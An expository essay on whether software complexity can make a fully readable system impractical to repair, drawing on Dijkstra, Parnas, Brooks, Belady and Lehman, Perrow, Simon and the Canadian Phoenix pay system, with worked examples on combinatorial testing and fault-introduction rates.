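# Can complexity make a system that is understood in principle impossible to repair?

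## What it means for an understood system to be beyond repair

Software maintenance keeps a computer system in service after people have begun to use it. Much of it is repair, which means finding and removing defects. Maintainers can usually read every instruction in the system, but they still fail to find some defects and remove others only by creating new ones. Engineers and computer scientists disagree about whether complexity alone can put a system beyond repair when nothing in it is secret. The same question now arises for trained neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples.

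### Faults, failures and coupling

Suppose a small shop's website is meant to charge for delivery only on orders below £50, but the programmer wrote the comparison wrongly, so it also charges on orders of exactly £50. The mistaken comparison is a *fault* (commonly called a bug), which is a defect in a system's code, design, configuration or, in a neural network, learned parameters. Charging a customer for delivery on a £50 order is a *failure*, which is wrong behaviour that someone can observe. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until it causes an error in the system's internal state, and add that many such errors never become visible outside the system. The fault in the shop's website can lie dormant for years, until a customer's order comes to exactly £50.

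Suppose the programmer corrects the comparison, but the correction stops discount vouchers from working. A *regression* is a failure like this one, in which a change breaks something that used to work.

A *module* is a part of a system that other parts use only through a stated interface. The shop's delivery calculator is a module if the rest of the site sends it an address and a total, gets back a price, and relies on nothing else about it. *Coupling* is the degree to which changing one part alters the behaviour of others. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that indexes lines of text. In one design, every part worked directly on the stored text, so changing how it was stored meant changing every part. In the other, a single module handled storage, so only that module had to change.

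*Monitoring* means measuring a running system to detect failures and gather evidence of their causes. The shop might count refund requests each hour and log every price the site calculates.

### What "understood" can mean

An engineer who says she understands the shop's site may mean only that she knows what each part does. She may mean that she also knows how the parts interact, for instance that the voucher module reduces the total before the delivery module reads it. Or she may mean that she can predict what the whole site will do with any order.

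In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) distinguished knowing how a system's parts work from knowing how the whole behaves. He roughly defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way, so that inferring the properties of the whole is not trivial even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. He did not think that the whole contained anything mysterious beyond these. In his words, "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, but nobody has worked out the result of perfect play.

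*Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two reasons why prediction can fail. The first, *epistemic complexity*, comes from people's lack of knowledge of a system whose relationships they could in principle work out. Those relationships may be simple and hardly change, but there may still be so many that understanding them is "practically impossible". In the paper's example, engineers could in principle deduce which parts of a design meet which requirements, but without the right tools they may have no practical way to do it. The second, *inherent complexity*, comes from relationships that keep changing while the system runs, so analysis in advance cannot determine them.

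Sommerville and colleagues cite Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) for the word "epistemic", which Rushby applied to uncertainty that further observation reduces. For example, someone who doubts whether a coin is fair can find out by tossing it many times, but she still won't know how the next toss will land.

The standard illustration of inherent complexity is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US share prices dropped by over 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Sommerville and colleagues stress that no software bug caused it. The trigger was one hurried sale of $4.1 billion in futures contracts. Trading programs that belonged to separate firms reacted to the sale and to one another in ways their developers had not foreseen. The case is hard to reconcile with the idea that every failure has a fault behind it.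 If there was a fault, it lay in the combined system, which nobody had designed. Inherent complexity ruled out working through the system's behaviour beforehand, but it did not prevent an explanation afterwards, since US regulators published theirs within five months.

A system that people understand in principle but cannot repair would be a case of epistemic complexity. Sommerville and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this kind of complexity. They judge software engineering very effective where inherent complexity is low and one organisation controls all the parts. They also expect epistemic complexity to keep growing as systems get larger.

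### The four steps of a repair

Avižienis and colleagues divide the removal of a fault into verification, diagnosis, correction and a second round of verification. Someone has to notice the failure, find the fault, correct it without causing harm, and check that the correction had no unwanted consequences. A repair needs all four steps, so it fails if any one of them is impossible.

Noticing a failure requires some way to tell right behaviour from wrong. A pocket calculator is enough to check a delivery charge, but checking is harder when a system's answers vary even when it is working properly. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, complained of worse responses. Three infrastructure bugs were the cause, though the problem looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind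 Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Smaller effects are even harder to detect. Suppose a system normally gets 5% of its answers wrong and a fault raises this to 5.1%. To tell the two rates apart with any confidence, someone must check several hundred thousand answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If each check takes an expert an hour, the work would take one person centuries.

Software faults can be hard to find, even though software, unlike machinery, does not wear out and, as Rushby puts it, a software fault is certain to produce its failure whenever the circumstances that activate it arise. Engineers have to recreate those circumstances, and several faults at once make the symptoms harder to interpret. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks of widely differing symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks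 of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms differed because three unrelated product changes were each affecting a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. The search was hard but not impossible. Anthropic traced all three causes, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) gives 20 April as the date by which it had resolved them. The search becomes impossible in practice when engineers cannot reproduce the failure and have no record of the conditions in which it occurred, or when the possible causes outnumber the checks that anyone can make.

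Whether a change does harm depends largely on how tightly the system's parts are coupled. If a programmer corrects a part that forty others rely on, perhaps even on its mistakes, she has to know how the change will affect all forty. If her repairs introduce faults as fast as they remove them, she never finishes. Sometimes the obstacle is lack of access. Avižienis and colleagues call systems in which nobody can practically remove a fault "closed systems", and give the hardware of a deep space probe as an example. Engineers on the ground may know exactly which component is bad but have no way to replace it.

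Confirming the change can be the hardest step, as Rushby shows with airliners. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, and none of these failures is to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Random testing under realistic conditions can measure rates down to about 10⁻⁴ per hour. Rushby reports that a suitable test campaign for 10⁻⁹ could take a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Even if the software were flawless, testers could not establish that by running it. This is why the guidelines for airborne software concentrate on how developers build and check a program, and why Rushby looks to mathematical proof.

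None of these obstacles makes repair impossible in principle, which would mean that no repair exists, or that no procedure could find one even with unlimited time. Contradictory requirements can do so. If the shop promises free delivery on every order over £50 and also promises its courier that customers will pay a delivery charge on every parcel to an island, no program can keep both promises for a £60 order from an island. A repair that is merely expensive is one the owners could pay for, though with difficulty. A system is *uncorrectable in practice* when a repair exists in principle but the available time, money, people and tools are not enough to carry it out. The term is therefore relative to those resources. Three programmers may fail to fix a fault in a week that thirty could fix in a year, or that one could fix with a better search tool, so anyone who calls a system uncorrectable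 should name the resources they have in mind.

### Sixty settings

Suppose the shop's software has grown to sixty on-off settings (show prices with tax, accept vouchers, remember the last address) and the engineers fully understand each one. Every setting doubles the number of possible combinations, so sixty settings give 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A machine that tests 1,000 combinations a second tests about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ a year and would need about 36 million years to test them all. A thousand such machines would need about 36,000 years, but ten more settings would multiply the combinations by 1,024 and bring the time back above 36 million years.

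So nobody will ever test every combination. Whether anyone needs to depends on how the settings interact. If each setting works or fails regardless of the others, two tests are enough, one with everything on and one with everything off. If a failure can depend on a pair of settings, fourteen tests are enough. The first twelve come from numbering the settings from 0 to 59 and writing each number as six binary digits. Each digit position gets two tests, one that switches on only the settings with a 1 in that position and one that switches on only the rest. Any two settings differ in at least one digit, so these twelve tests include both ways of having one on and the other off. The last two tests, all on and all off, cover the cases where both settings are on or both are off.

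More generally, if a failure appears only when *k* specific settings are each in a particular position, a random combination triggers it with probability 1 in 2ᵏ. At 1,000 tests a second, the average wait is an eighth of a second for seven settings, twelve days for thirty, 35 years for forty, and 36 million years for all sixty. The practical limit therefore depends much more on how many settings the failure requires than on how many the system has.

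The Linux kernel has more than 12,000 options that its builders can set, but most known configuration faults depend on only a few options. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016) reports that developers can expose almost 84% of the faults it examined in real programs by switching one or two options, though a few faults need as many as seven. In *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) report that tests that exploit this pattern give a 20- to 700-fold saving, with fault detection close to that of exhaustive testing. Real options also require or exclude one another, which schemes that pair every setting with every other, like the fourteen tests, ignore. These constraints make it hard to compute the smallest adequate set of tests, but Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025), in *How Low Can We Go?*, found a provably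 smallest set for a system with 1,179 options.

The 84% covers only faults that somebody has found, and a fault that needs thirty settings to line up is just the sort that nobody would have found. Testing every configuration avoids this problem. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) did so in *Test them all, is it worth it?* for JHipster, a program that generates web applications. Of its 26,257 valid configurations, 35.70% failed. Six interactions, none involving more than four options, accounted for most of those failures. The twelve configurations that JHipster's developers routinely tested had caught none of the six faults.

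That result supports the optimists, but JHipster is a small system. Fifteen independent on/off switches would give more combinations than it has. Halin and colleagues observe that nothing in theory prevents exhaustive testing as long as the effort is acceptable. Their tests took eight person-months of preparation and 4,376 hours of processor time, or ten minutes per configuration. At that rate, testing every combination of the shop's sixty settings would take about 22 trillion years of processor time.

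### Three views

Some argue that growing complexity sets a practical limit on repair, and Parnas later based this argument on the discrete states of software. Defenders of modular design reply that large systems stay repairable if engineers can search and change one module at a time. Others think the argument about diagnosis matters less than it seems, because operators who can get a system working again often don't need to find the fault. The disagreement is over whether engineers can still find the faults that matter, whether repairs create faults faster than they remove them, whether testing the parts separately shows how the whole will behave, and whether restoring service without knowing the cause is good enough.

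## The view that growing complexity sets a practical limit on repair

Those who think complexity can prevent repair accept that maintainers can read every instruction. They argue that as a system grows, more parts have to be right and each repair can do damage in more places, until at some size repairs no longer reduce the number of faults.

### A thousand parts

In *Structured programming* (1969), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra imagined a program with N parts, each with a probability p of being correct. The probability that the whole program works is at most pᴺ. If a thousand parts are each 99.9% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are is only about 37%. With ten thousand such parts, it is about 1 in 22,000. For a thousand parts to have a 90% chance of all being correct, each could have only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being faulty. Combining small parts into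 bigger ones doesn't help, because the bigger ones are less likely to be correct and the product is the same.

Testing cannot easily make up the difference. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) described a computer at his university with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each multiplication took only tens of microseconds. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

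pᴺ is a weaker argument about repair than it looks, because it gives the chance that a program is perfect before anyone has corrected it. A thousand parts with a 0.1% fault rate contain one faulty part on average, and if the engineers find and correct that part, the program is fine. The formula also assumes that faults occur independently. In practice one misunderstanding can cause faults in many parts, and when faults cluster like this, a program with the same fault rate is more likely to have none. In the extreme case, where all thousand parts are right or wrong together, the chance of having none is 99.9% rather than 37%. But every part can be correct and the combination still wrong, which is why Dijkstra called pᴺ a ceiling.

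Dijkstra used the formula to argue for better structure. If a program makes N two-way choices one after another, tracing every route through it means following 2ᴺ routes of N steps each. Working out what each choice achieves on its own, and then reasoning only about those results, takes 3N steps. For twenty choices, that is 60 steps instead of about 21 million. Dijkstra wrote that if the labour of checking a program still grew exponentially with its size, "we had better admit defeat". He believed good structure would prevent this, but admitted that he had tried it only on small programs and had no experimental evidence for large ones.

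### Why one case says little about the next

David Parnas argued for modules in a 1972 paper and later gave one of the best-known arguments that they are not enough. In 1985 he sat on a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. He resigned and submitted eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

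The first essay is about why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Continuous functions describe most of what traditional engineers build, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. An engineer who knows how a beam bends under ten tonnes and under twelve can predict fairly well how it will bend under eleven. A program moves between separate states, so its results for two inputs may not show what it will do with one between them. In the shop from the previous section, a tester could try orders of £49.99 and £50.01, get the right delivery charge on both, and still miss the fault at exactly £50. Dijkstra made the same contrast with a hammer in *A position paper on Software Reliability*. People can learn to use a hammer from experience because its response varies smoothly with what they do, which is true of few programs.

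Engineers built systems with separate states before computers, but those systems had few enough states that engineers could test them all. Computer circuits have too many states for that, but they consist largely of copies of small units, and engineers can test one unit exhaustively. Software also has too many states to test, and it lacks this repetition. Parnas concluded that this difference was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

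Parnas agreed that dividing a program into modules helps, since people can analyse each small module completely. But a real system has many different modules, and surprises arise because nobody can take in all the conditions that their interactions produce. Finding the right division is also hard unless designers have built something similar before. On a new kind of problem, they overlook difficult decisions and create modules that aren't really separate. From 1977 he had led a project for the US Navy to rebuild an aircraft program using the best academic methods. He reported that these methods reduced errors and the need for testing, but didn't eliminate either.

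Mathematical proof might replace testing, but Parnas said in 1985 that the proofs he had seen covered well under 500 lines of code and that the formulas were often harder to understand than the program. This part of his argument is now dated, because in 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The kernel is still far smaller than the systems Parnas had in mind. He also objected that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong, and this objection applies to programs of any size.

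The lack of continuity is real, but it does not mean that every state needs checking. The studies in the previous section found that most known configuration faults depend on one or two settings. Parnas showed that engineers cannot safely infer untested behaviour from tested behaviour, but his essays give no evidence of how often the untested behaviour turns out to be wrong.

### Software that nobody can try out first

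Parnas objected to the missile-defence software more because of the conditions in which it would run than because of its size. The program would have to tell warheads from decoys when nobody knew beforehand what either would look like. It would run on whichever computers and communication links survived an attack. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and there would be no time to correct it once the attack began.

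Parnas thought these last two points decisive because of how ordinary software becomes usable. Programmers expect to make mistakes, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. A company releases the program when the rate at which new errors turn up has fallen to a level that managers accept, and correction continues in the field. He described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He argued that software becomes reliable only through such changes, and that a war lasting minutes would leave no time for them. He wrote that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect twenty more years of research to change this.

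Some distinguished engineers disagreed, and Adams (1990) collected their views in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a famously troubled IBM operating system, saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, said any progress towards a missile defence would be a major achievement, even if it did not make nuclear weapons obsolete. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories said the American telephone network had already demonstrated most of what the system needed. However, designers who worked on that network told Congress that new equipment rarely performs reliably when first installed, even after rigorous tests.

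Much of the disagreement was about how reliable the system had to be. Brooks asked how good was good enough, and Parnas answered that the users must know, with high confidence, that the system would not fail catastrophically. If 10,000 missiles are on their way, a defence that stops each one with a probability of 99.9% lets through about ten. A defence that works perfectly 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise stops nothing also lets through ten on average, but when it fails, all 10,000 get through. A single design fault shared by every part of the system can cause this kind of total failure. Cohen might have been satisfied with a defence that stopped most of the missiles most of the time, but Parnas wanted grounds for ruling out a total collapse. In 1988 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, partly supported him. Adams reports that it found no evidence that foreseeable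 methods could ensure that the software would not fail catastrophically on first use.

Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, later disputed the premise that software is hard to make reliable. He argued that software is the easiest of all tools to control, because engineers can test it without damaging it and repair it a piece at a time, and it always responds the same way to identical inputs under identical conditions. Programs have bugs, he said, because buyers won't pay to remove them. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost closer to $2,000 than $200, and said he wouldn't buy it. But he thought a government defending itself against nuclear attack would pay for thorough debugging.

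Halpern is surely right that commercial software is worse than it needs to be. But spending more improves reliability mainly by funding more testing and correction, and Parnas objected that the most important test could not take place. Halpern also comes close to the pessimists' view of repair by conceding that a program "reverts to pre-release condition" when programmers revise it, and so becomes shaky again.

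So the essays make a strong case about one unusual system, but they do not show that a payroll program or an operating system is beyond repair. If anything, Parnas's account of how ordinary software becomes reliable suggests that such software can be repaired, as long as people can keep using it, seeing it fail and correcting it.

### When each repair makes new faults

That proviso fails if the corrections do as much harm as good. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) wrote that fixing a defect has "a substantial (20-50 percent) chance of introducing another", which he called two steps forward and one step back.

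Let the *new-fault rate*, r, be the average number of new faults that each repair introduces. If a system starts with N faults and each repair removes one, the first N repairs leave about Nr new faults. Removing those takes Nr more repairs, which leave Nr² faults, and so on. The total number of repairs is therefore

N + Nr + Nr² + Nr³ + … = N/(1−r), provided that r is below 1.

The same result follows from the net gain. Each repair reduces the stock of faults by 1−r on average, so clearing N faults takes N/(1−r) repairs. For a system with 1,000 faults:

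| New-fault rate (r) | Repairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 |
| 1 or more | no finite number |

At r = 1, the number of faults stays on average where it started, however long the maintainers work, and above 1 it grows. Just below 1, small increases in r greatly increase the number of repairs needed. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10,000 repairs, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.25 adds only 83.

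If r is between 0.2 and 0.5, as Brooks estimated, maintenance costs 1.25 to 2 times as much as it would if every repair were clean. Repair is then expensive but nowhere near impossible. Brooks gave no data for his range. It describes the chance that a fix introduces another fault, so r would be somewhat higher if a bad fix sometimes introduces several. Adams quotes a wider range, 5 to 50%, from the missile-defence debate. Neither estimate comes near 1, though researchers have since measured r in real projects.

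For the pessimists to be right, r has to rise as a system grows or ages, and Brooks explained why it might. A defect appears as a local failure but often has effects throughout the system, most of them not obvious. The programmer who repairs it is usually not the one who wrote the code, and is often a junior or a trainee, so she corrects the local symptom and overlooks the distant effects. The more tightly the parts are coupled, the more distant effects there are. Suppose, for illustration, that each part that depends on the repaired one has a 2% chance of breaking. With 10 dependent parts r is 0.2, with 25 it is 0.5, and with 50 it reaches 1. A system can therefore go from manageable to hopeless even if its maintainers are as skilled as before.

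Brooks recommended rerunning all the old tests after every fix, which he admitted was very costly. These tests lower r by catching regressions before users encounter them, but they catch only the regressions that somebody has written a test for.

### Whether disorder always grows

Brooks took much of his pessimism from two IBM researchers, Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman, who had studied the history of OS/360, the operating system whose development Brooks had managed. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) stated three laws. A system in use keeps changing until its owners judge it cheaper to freeze it and build another. Its disorder, which Belady and Lehman called entropy, increases unless someone does specific work to reduce it. Its growth follows smooth long-term trends, although it looks erratic from release to release.

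Disorder is hard to measure, so they used the share of the system's modules that programmers had to touch to produce each release. Their fitted curve rises from about 14% of the modules at the start to about 62% by the twentieth release. They also noticed that releases that added more than about 400 modules ran into trouble. One needed an unplanned clean-up release, and after another, the system was split in two. They thought programmers under pressure tended to remove a fault's symptoms instead of its cause.

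In the simplest of their theoretical models, programmers remove faults exactly as fast as they create them, so the number of faults stays constant. The faults still become harder to deal with, because more and more of them are by-products of earlier repairs, and in the model the number of different fault histories doubles with each release. A maintainer then has to know both the system's present state and how it got there.

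In another of the models, a team of fixed size divides its time between adding modules and repairing faults, and the system generates more faults as it grows. Suppose the team works 1,000 hours a week, each repair takes ten hours and introduces 0.2 new faults (r = 0.2), and each module produces 0.1 faults a week. At 800 modules, the modules produce 80 faults a week and the repairs produce another 20. Correcting all 100 takes the full 1,000 hours, so the system can grow no further. If r is 0.5, the limit is 500 modules, and as r approaches 1 the limit falls to zero. If the owner of the 800-module system cuts the team to 600 hours, the limit drops to 480 modules and faults accumulate. This seems to be the most precise version of the claim that complexity limits repair. In this version, the limit depends on the size of the team as well as on the system, and the owner can raise it by hiring people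 or lowering r.

Belady and Lehman based their analysis on only 21 observations from one system and warned that these had to be treated with extreme care. The share of modules touched is a poor guide to disorder, since a release with ambitious new features will touch more modules even if the code is tidy. Brooks wrote that the number of affected modules increased exponentially, but Belady and Lehman found that an exponential curve and a much gentler quadratic one both fitted the data, and they chose the quadratic because it was simpler.

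Lehman and his colleagues revised the laws repeatedly, and by 1996 there were eight. Researchers have generally confirmed that software in use keeps changing and growing, but have found less support for the claims about how it grows. In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu examined 96 versions of the Linux kernel and found that its growth had been accelerating for years, although Lehman's work predicted that growth would slow as complexity increased. Much of the new code consisted of drivers for different devices, which are largely independent of one another. Linux may have avoided the slowdown because it could grow without much extra coupling between its parts.

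The second law is hard to test because it makes an exception for systems that people work to keep in order, and any system that does not become more disordered can be counted as one of these. It is probably better read as a warning about neglect. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) points out that programs change only when people change them, and *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (Lehman, 1980) denies that immutable laws of nature govern the process. If people create the disorder, they can also reduce it, though this takes work. Brooks was more pessimistic, believing that even the most skilful maintenance only delays the day when a system becomes unfixable and needs a complete redesign.

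### Accidents that operators cannot follow

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. (This is narrower than coupling in the sense of one part's effect on others.) A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but has plenty of slack, and a dam has little slack but is simple.

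Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was minor and easy to understand afterwards. Perrow also warned that adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one can interact with the rest of the plant.

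The part of Perrow's argument that is useful for repair is that a fault a six-month inquiry could explain can still be impossible, in practice, to correct in an hour. Investigators explained the Three Mile Island accident in detail, but the operators had needed that explanation while the reactor was overheating.

His claim that such accidents are inevitable is more doubtful. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. The operations were complex and left little room for delay, but the crews had very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior sailors stop an operation. Perrow's supporters can reply that a good record does not rule out a future disaster. Since Perrow gave no way to measure his two properties, it is hard to say what record would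 count against his claim.

### Programs that outlive their authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about large programs that many programmers had patched over many years. In "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he describes how the original designers leave, nobody has a complete picture of what the program does, and the institution that owns it can no longer manage without it. People then hesitate to change the program because they cannot predict the effects, and they cannot replace it because nobody knows everything it does. He makes an exception for programs that rest on a strong theory, such as the laws of physics, because maintainers can use the theory to work out what a right answer looks like.

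Parnas made a related complaint about the "expert systems" of 1980s artificial intelligence. Programmers built them by collecting rules of thumb and adding another whenever the existing ones got a case wrong. He thought people understood the resulting programs' behaviour poorly and could hardly predict it. He had read that the standard success story, a program for configuring computers, had become very hard to maintain.

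Weizenbaum describes a loss of knowledge. The code can still be read, and someone with enough time could work out what it does, so the complexity is epistemic. Documentation and stable teams would prevent much of this loss. His argument is strongest where the loss has already happened, because recovering the knowledge may by then cost more than the owner can pay.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

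In early 2016 the Canadian government launched Phoenix, a system to pay about 290,000 public servants. Some were paid too little, some too much and some nothing. *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), a report by the Auditor General of Canada, found that outstanding pay errors exceeded half a billion dollars by June 2017. The responsible department planned to spend about $540 million on a solution, but the auditors expected it to take years and cost much more. In February 2018 the government announced that it would eventually abandon Phoenix, and in 2025 it chose a commercial product, Dayforce, as the replacement. Departments were to move to Dayforce in stages, so Phoenix was due to keep paying many public servants beyond 2026.

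Complexity clearly played a part. The government's agreements with its employees had produced more than 80,000 pay rules, and the department had heavily customised an off-the-shelf product to handle them. Such rules interact, so a promotion entered late can alter overtime that the system has already paid under an agreement that has since changed.

The auditors nevertheless blamed people. In *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the Auditor General called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". In 2012 the contractor, IBM, had said that the system would cost $274 million to build, but the approved budget was $155 million. The officials in charge stayed within the budget by removing or postponing functions and reducing testing. They cancelled a pilot in one department and went ahead despite knowing of serious problems. Meanwhile, the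 government was removing about 1,200 pay advisers, who knew how to handle unusual cases.

The old system, which was about forty years old, had paid much the same workforce under much the same rules with the advisers' help, so the rules alone did not make accurate pay impossible. They did mean that much of the knowledge needed to apply them was in the advisers' heads, as Weizenbaum would have expected, and that the managers' shortcuts did far more damage than they would have done in a simple payroll. Phoenix is good evidence that an owner can give up on a system that people could in principle repair. It does not show that r had come anywhere near 1, because the audits counted pay errors and unanswered requests and did not measure how many new faults each correction introduced.

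## The view that modular design keeps large systems repairable

Defenders of modular design mostly agree with the pessimists about tangled systems, but deny that size alone makes a system impossible to repair. If the parts can affect one another only in a few known ways, a maintainer can search, correct and check one part at a time. On this view, a very large system is no harder to repair than many small ones. Mozilla has even claimed that its Firefox browser is modular enough for engineers to remove all its defects.

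### Two watchmakers

Simon illustrated the idea with two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whoever answers must put down his work. Tempus builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora joins ten parts into a unit that holds together by itself, then ten of these units into a larger one, then ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has 111 assemblies to complete (100 + 10 + 1), but a call makes him lose only his work on the one in his hands.

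Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which Simon put at 44 in a million. Hora finishes an assembly of ten parts with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Tempus also loses about 100 parts' work at each interruption, and Hora about five. From these figures, Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is about double the true figure, because Simon counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts' work, although nine in ten of them reach the full ten. Tempus picks up a part about 2.3 million times per watch and Hora about 1,170 times, a ratio of roughly 2,000.

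Tempus's chance of finishing a watch without a call is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which has the same form as Dijkstra's pᴺ. Hora's chance is even lower, since he has 1,110 joins to make. His design only reduces how much work each call destroys. Similarly, modules don't stop programmers from making mistakes, but they can limit how much of the system a mistake spoils and how much of it somebody has to redo.

Another of Simon's examples is closer to finding a fault. A safe has ten dials with 100 positions each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct position, he needs about fifty attempts per dial, or 500 in all. Testing one module gives a maintainer similar information. This method works only if the correct position of each dial doesn't depend on the positions of the others.

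### Rooms with thick walls

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with those within them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the rest over short periods, and over long periods the others affect it only through their overall state.

His example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, after a few hours those within each room will be about equally warm, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

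Simon admitted that only a tiny fraction of imaginable systems have this property. He thought it common in nature because complex things that form from stable smaller units, as Hora's watches do, have time to evolve. He also allowed that complex systems without it may exist but escape our understanding. Neither point offers a maintainer much reassurance, because programs have the property only if programmers build it in and preserve it. The heavily patched programs that worried Weizenbaum had largely lost it.

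The analogy with heat also fails in one respect. A small leak through a wall changes the temperature next door only slightly, but a rarely used connection in software can do as much damage as a busy one. This is another example of the discontinuity Parnas described. For a program to count as nearly decomposable, its parts must seldom communicate and its engineers must know every route by which one part can affect another.

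### Six groups of ten

Suppose the shop's sixty settings fall into six groups of ten (delivery, vouchers, display and so on), and that no setting affects anything outside its own group. Each group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 tests cover everything that can go wrong. The machine that would need 36 million years to test every combination of all sixty settings can run these tests in about six seconds.

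Suppose one voucher setting also affects delivery charges. The tester has to run all the delivery tests twice, once with that setting on and once with it off, which adds 1,024 tests and brings the total to 7,168. If any voucher setting can interact with any delivery setting, the two groups become a single group of twenty settings, with more than a million combinations.

| Dependencies between groups | Tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
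|---|---|---|
| None | 6,144 | 6 seconds |
| One setting affects one other group | 7,168 | 7 seconds |
| One setting affects all five other groups | 11,264 | 11 seconds |
| Two groups interact freely | 1,052,672 | 18 minutes |
| Three groups interact freely | about 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| All six groups interact freely | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36 million years |

Narrow dependencies require little extra testing as long as the tester knows about them. If she wrongly believes that vouchers never affect delivery, she will leave the voucher settings at their usual values while she tests the delivery group. All 6,144 tests may then pass despite a delivery fault that appears only when one voucher setting changes, and she could not tell from the results that she had grouped the settings wrongly.

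### Hiding decisions that are likely to change

The indexing program in Parnas's 1972 paper reads lines of text and makes extra versions of each by repeatedly moving its first word to the end. From "The cat sat", it makes "cat sat the" and "sat the cat". It then lists all the versions alphabetically, so a reader can look up a line under any of its words.

Parnas proposed starting from a list of the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and having each module hide one of them from the rest. For example, the module that stores the text supplies any character on request, given its line, word and position, and no other module depends on how the text is stored. Most programmers would instead have made each step of the processing a module, with one each to read, shift, sort and print the lines. Parnas considered five likely changes and asked which modules each one would affect.

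| Decision that might change | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | all | 1 |
| Packing characters four to a word of memory | all | 1 |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | at least 2 | 1 |

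Parnas pointed out that the two designs could use the same algorithms and data formats, and might even be identical once assembled into a running program. They differ in what a programmer has to know before she can safely change something. Hiding decisions therefore reduces epistemic complexity, because nobody needs to understand as much at once.

Modular design should also keep the new-fault rate, r, low. In the earlier illustration, r reached 1 when fifty parts depended on the repaired one. If the repair changes only what a module hides from other parts, it does not affect those fifty parts, and r depends only on mistakes inside the module.

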